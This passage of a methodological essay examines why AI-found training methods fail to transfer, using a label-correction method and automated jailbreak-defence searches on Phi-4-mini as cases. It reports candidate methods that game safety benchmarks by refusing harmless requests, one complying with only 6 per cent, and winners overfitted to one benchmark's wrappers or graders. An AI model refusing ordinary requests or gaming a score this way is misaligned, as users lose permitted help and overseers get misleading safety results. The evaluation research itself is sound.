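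Weak margins stop the correction almost completely. Suppose the teacher is right 75 per cent of the time and chooses B. The method switches the label to A only if the margin is above ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10, so the model must give A a probability above 75 per cent. If the model gives A only 55 per cent, the margin is 0.2 and the label stays B.

Wen and colleagues blame margins of this sort but don't report their size, which they could have measured before any training. Suppose the model's preferences are strong enough to overturn 200 of 10,000 labels and are right in 140 of those cases. The method would fix 140 labels and spoil 60, so accuracy would rise only from 75 to 75.8 per cent. If the preferences could overturn 2,000 labels and were right equally often, accuracy would rise to 83 per cent. Running the model on the comparisons is enough to count the strong margins. Correct labels for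 about 200 of the disputed comparisons would then show how often the preferences are right. A researcher who got the first result could have recorded a prediction of failure and skipped the training.

Because the researchers suspect their own single-token forced choice, the most informative follow-up is to let Sonnet 4 reason before choosing, measure the new margins, and then rerun the method:

| New margins | Result of rerunning the method | Best explanation |
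|---|---|---|
| Strong and usually right | Clear improvement | The researchers had elicited the preferences badly |
| Still weak or often wrong | No improvement | The condition the method needs is missing in this domain |
| Strong and usually right | No improvement | Overfitting becomes more likely |

Two controls are necessary before anyone accepts the last row. The first is to run the production code on the original Qwen models. If it doesn't score close to the original 0.78, the code may be faulty. The second is to train Sonnet 4 on correct labels, which would show how much improvement was possible. If correct labels added only one point, a gain of 0.5 points would be half the possible improvement, and the trial would need a much larger test set to detect it.

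Success in the first row would support the idea behind EM Posterior more than the exact recipe, because the original method used single-token choices and adding reasoning changes that component. Wen and colleagues didn't allow such changes when they transferred methods to mathematics and code, and under their rule the method would still count as having failed here.

### Jailbreak searches on one benchmark

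Overfitting is a stronger explanation for the single-benchmark jailbreak searches, because their winning methods gained almost nothing on unseen benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used the same target model, Phi-4-mini, for all three teams. The teams proposed 1,188 methods. Of these, 453 reached training and scoring, and 405 of those passed the checks on general capability and excessive refusal.

| Benchmark used for scoring | Median agent's best method | Methods that passed the refusal check | Methods that failed it |
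|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | 43.1% | 95.2% |

The percentages are shares of headroom closed on the team's own benchmark. On the three unseen benchmarks, each team's winner improved on one and got worse on two.

The methods that failed the check owed much of their success to refusing more requests overall. One of the resulting models complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, when the check required at least 58 per cent. But more refusal doesn't explain why the accepted winners failed to transfer to unseen benchmarks. A model that refuses more of everything should do better on any benchmark of harmful requests, whether or not it was seen before. This suggests that the winning models had learned something narrower than a general tendency to refuse.

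The other causes don't fit well either. With about 200 questions per benchmark, noise could hide an average improvement of around 0.05, but not one close in size to the gains on the teams' own benchmarks. Luck in selecting the winners can't account for such large gains. Poor adaptation to a new model is also unlikely, because the target model never changed.

The account may still be incomplete. The benchmarks put harmful requests in different adversarial wrappers and use different graders, so each winner may depend on one kind of wrapper or on what one grader accepts. The easiest test is to regrade the existing answers with another benchmark's grader, since this needs no training. The researchers could then put requests from the unseen benchmarks into the wrapper the team had trained against. If the winner resists these requests, it depends on the wrapper. If it fails on them too, it has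 probably overfitted to the particular requests in its own benchmark.

The researchers should also test more than the three winners. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a paper on AI-evolved programs for training simulated robots, notes that testing one program from each source task doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of that particular program. One of its programs transferred poorly, but a later stage of the search had already replaced it with a better one, so the result didn't show whether the final winner would also transfer poorly. Each of the three jailbreak teams had eight agents, so the researchers could test every agent's best method. If all 24 fail to transfer, the benchmark is a more likely cause than an unlucky choice of winner.

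Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of generalisation depends on the benchmark and is hard to predict without running the experiment. If they are right, this is a problem for premise 2 as well as premise 4. But they report no attempt to predict it by ablation, so although nobody predicted the failures, the experiment doesn't show that they were unpredictable.

### When a later explanation can rescue a method

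After an unexplained failure, someone will usually propose a dependency that would explain it. The explanation should count in the method's favour only if it correctly predicts the result in a new domain that was not used in the search or in forming the explanation.

The new prediction should preferably be that the method will work. An overfitted method fails in most distant domains, so another failure does little to distinguish it from a sound method with a limited scope. Suppose an overfitted method works in 10 per cent of distant domains, while a sound one works in 80 per cent of those that meet its condition and 10 per cent of those that don't. A prediction of failure then has a 90 per cent chance of being correct whether the method is overfitted or sound, but a prediction of success is eight times as likely to be correct if the method is sound.

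For the method that worked on mathematics but failed on code, this means checking that it works on another task where the student's zero-shot predictions are good. For the jailbreak winners, it means trying new harmful requests in the familiar wrapper. In the Sonnet 4 trial, better margins on the same data would be a useful test of the diagnosis, but a rescue under this rule would also need a correct prediction on another dataset or model.

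If the prediction fails and the researcher proposes another condition, they should report every explanation tried and test each one on a fresh domain. Until an explanation passes its test, nobody should rely on the method outside its development set. This applies even without proof of overfitting, because users have no more reason to trust a method that failed for an unknown reason than one known to have overfit.

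### Developing on more benchmarks

Chen and colleagues recommend that agents optimise on as many benchmarks as possible by default, and Wen and colleagues similarly advise searching on several datasets. Both recommendations are meant to prevent narrow methods from winning, whereas ablation is a way to find out afterwards how narrow the winner is.

No study has yet shown that ablations predict the failures of AI-found methods. The evidence for using more benchmarks is better. The main jailbreak search scored methods against three kinds of attack, and its winning method also improved on the held-out benchmark, while the winners of the single-benchmark searches gained almost nothing on average. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team sizes differed, and the single-benchmark prompt-injection method did transfer to one unseen benchmark.

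Each extra benchmark has to be run on every candidate during the search, so adding five to a search of 150 methods means 750 more evaluations. Ablations can wait until the search ends, because only the winner needs them. Removing ten parts singly and in pairs would take 56 training runs, or about 28 GPU-hours. If each run then needs scoring on four benchmarks, that adds 224 evaluations. Ablations on the data also take human effort, because someone has to suspect a pattern and edit it out without changing anything else.

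Scoring large models on many failures at once takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues estimate that covering ten failures with ordinary benchmarks would take 30 to 50 evaluations per model, so they used a single Petri audit of 548 conversations instead. Even so, twelve agents, each with eight H100 GPUs, ran for a week, using about 16,000 GPU-hours.

Good benchmarks are also scarce. For some failures the researchers couldn't find a separate held-out benchmark and had to split an existing one. Once they add a benchmark to the search, they can no longer use it as an independent test. *DiscoGen* (2026) can generate billions of distinct tasks in which agents search for machine-learning algorithms, so scarcity may not be a problem in that field. Safety benchmarks would be harder to generate because someone has to check that each one measures the intended failure, and tasks from one generator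 could all share the same artifact.

Adding more benchmarks can't expose a shortcut that works on all of them. When the agents optimised ten kinds of safety behaviour together on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 by refusing harmless requests more often. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 methods the checks rejected, 69 refused too much. The researchers caught the problem with a separate test for excessive refusal, which they had included because they anticipated this shortcut.

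Optimising on every benchmark can also discard useful specialised methods. A defence that stops nearly all attacks hidden in emails but does nothing against direct attacks would score 0 under the geometric mean if one benchmark contained only direct attacks. Ablations could show where the defence works and that it suits an email assistant, but they would not reveal the effect of any condition that nobody thought to vary.

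The two remedies work better together, provided the researchers keep at least one distant benchmark out of both. Ablations on an early winner can show which benchmark to add next. If they show that a jailbreak method depends on one kind of wrapper, a small set of attacks with a different wrapper will be more useful than several large datasets that use the same one.
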